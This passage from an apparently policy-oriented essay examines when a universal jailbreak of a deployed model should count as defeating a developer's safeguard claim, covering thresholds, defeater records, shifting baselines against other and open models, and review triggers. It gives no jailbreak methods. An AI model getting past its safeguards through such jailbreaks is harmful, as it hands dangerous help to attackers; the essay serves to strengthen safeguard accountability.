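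A developer that sets a fixed limit on the number of universal jailbreaks might set it too high, at 50 for example, or define a universal jailbreak so narrowly that almost nothing counts. It might also look less hard for jailbreaks once it knows that finding one more will start an awkward review. That is less of a problem when the trigger is how long hired testers take to find a jailbreak, provided the developer also commits to a minimum amount of testing. A limit of 50 would at least be public, so critics could object to it before anything went wrong.

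It also helps to write down why staff dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording, for each defeater, the reasons for including or dismissing it and the assumptions behind that judgement, so that reviewers can revisit it when circumstances change. In the private case, staff might note that they weren't worried because the jailbreak took a skilled person 50 hours, and that they assumed attackers had no automated tools. When such tools appear, the next reviewer can see from the note that the original reason no longer holds.

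### A baseline that falls as other safeguards fail

Comparing a jailbroken model with other models lets two companies each excuse a jailbreak by pointing to the other's model. The severity scales had the same problem. Suppose Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are equally capable, and either one, once jailbroken, would give the 10,000 graduates 20 extra successes. If only one company repairs its safeguards, attackers switch to the other model and the 20 extra successes remain. If both companies repair theirs, the number falls to zero.

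Each company's excuse would therefore be true, even though the two jailbreaks together account for all 20 successes. The error is in assessing one company at a time while treating the other's failure as fixed. As more companies fail, each company's claim becomes easier to defend.

Open models, which anyone can download, move the baseline even if no company's safeguards get worse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put them four to eight months behind the leading closed models. They are about 15 times easier to jailbreak, according to *State of Jailbreaks*. If a closed model stays on sale for a year and an open model matches it after six months, no jailbreak of the closed model could defeat its developer's claim during the second half of the year.

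The baseline can also move the other way. Suppose the free model runs on its owner's servers and the owner repairs its safeguards. The jailbreak of the developer's model that previously added nothing is now the easiest way to get dangerous help, so the developer's claim becomes false even though its own product hasn't changed. A comparison with a downloadable model is more stable, since nobody can recall the copies.

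Whether people can get the same help elsewhere still matters when a developer decides how to respond to a jailbreak, but Pollock's distinction between belief and action applies here too. A developer can say that its safeguards no longer do what it claimed and that repairing them is not urgent because that help is free elsewhere. Both companies in the example would then have recorded a failure, and a regulator could see that the two failures together matter.

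A fixed baseline becomes outdated, so a developer could update it on announced dates. Each update could include everything people can get from tools working as intended and exclude whatever they can get only by jailbreaking another model. This rule would exclude a comparison between two jailbroken models, but it might allow Anthropic's June 2026 comparison, because Anthropic described the work in Amazon's report as something defenders use other models for every day.

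### When the claim fails on every answer

A universal jailbreak defeats the safeguard claim on all four answers if it meets four conditions:

1. It works. Someone other than the finder can use it on the deployed model to get answers to most of the dangerous questions in a subject.
2. It stays open longer than the limit that the developer set in advance, counted from its first known use.
3. Its answers give the attackers in the threat model real uplift over a fixed baseline.
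4. They give more help than those attackers can get from any other available model, with or without a jailbreak.

The public jailbreak defeats the safeguard claim under all four standards, so a developer couldn't defend its original claim by adopting a more lenient standard.

But a developer shouldn't wait for proof of all four before it reopens the claim. Testing for uplift may take weeks, and an attacker could use the jailbreak in that time. Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, the claim is unsupported as soon as there is a serious unanswered doubt. The developer should start a review once somebody has reproduced a universal jailbreak, and end it when evidence supports an answer that meets its written standard. For the private jailbreak, the review could be short, since staff could use the records to show that they closed it in ten days. For the cheap one, staff would have to show that the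 same search no longer finds others.

Such reviews would not overwhelm a developer with strong safeguards, because universal jailbreaks of its models should be rare. A developer with weak safeguards might receive hundreds of reports, but a single review could cover all the jailbreaks that exploit the same missing defences. The number of reports would also be evidence against its safeguard claim.
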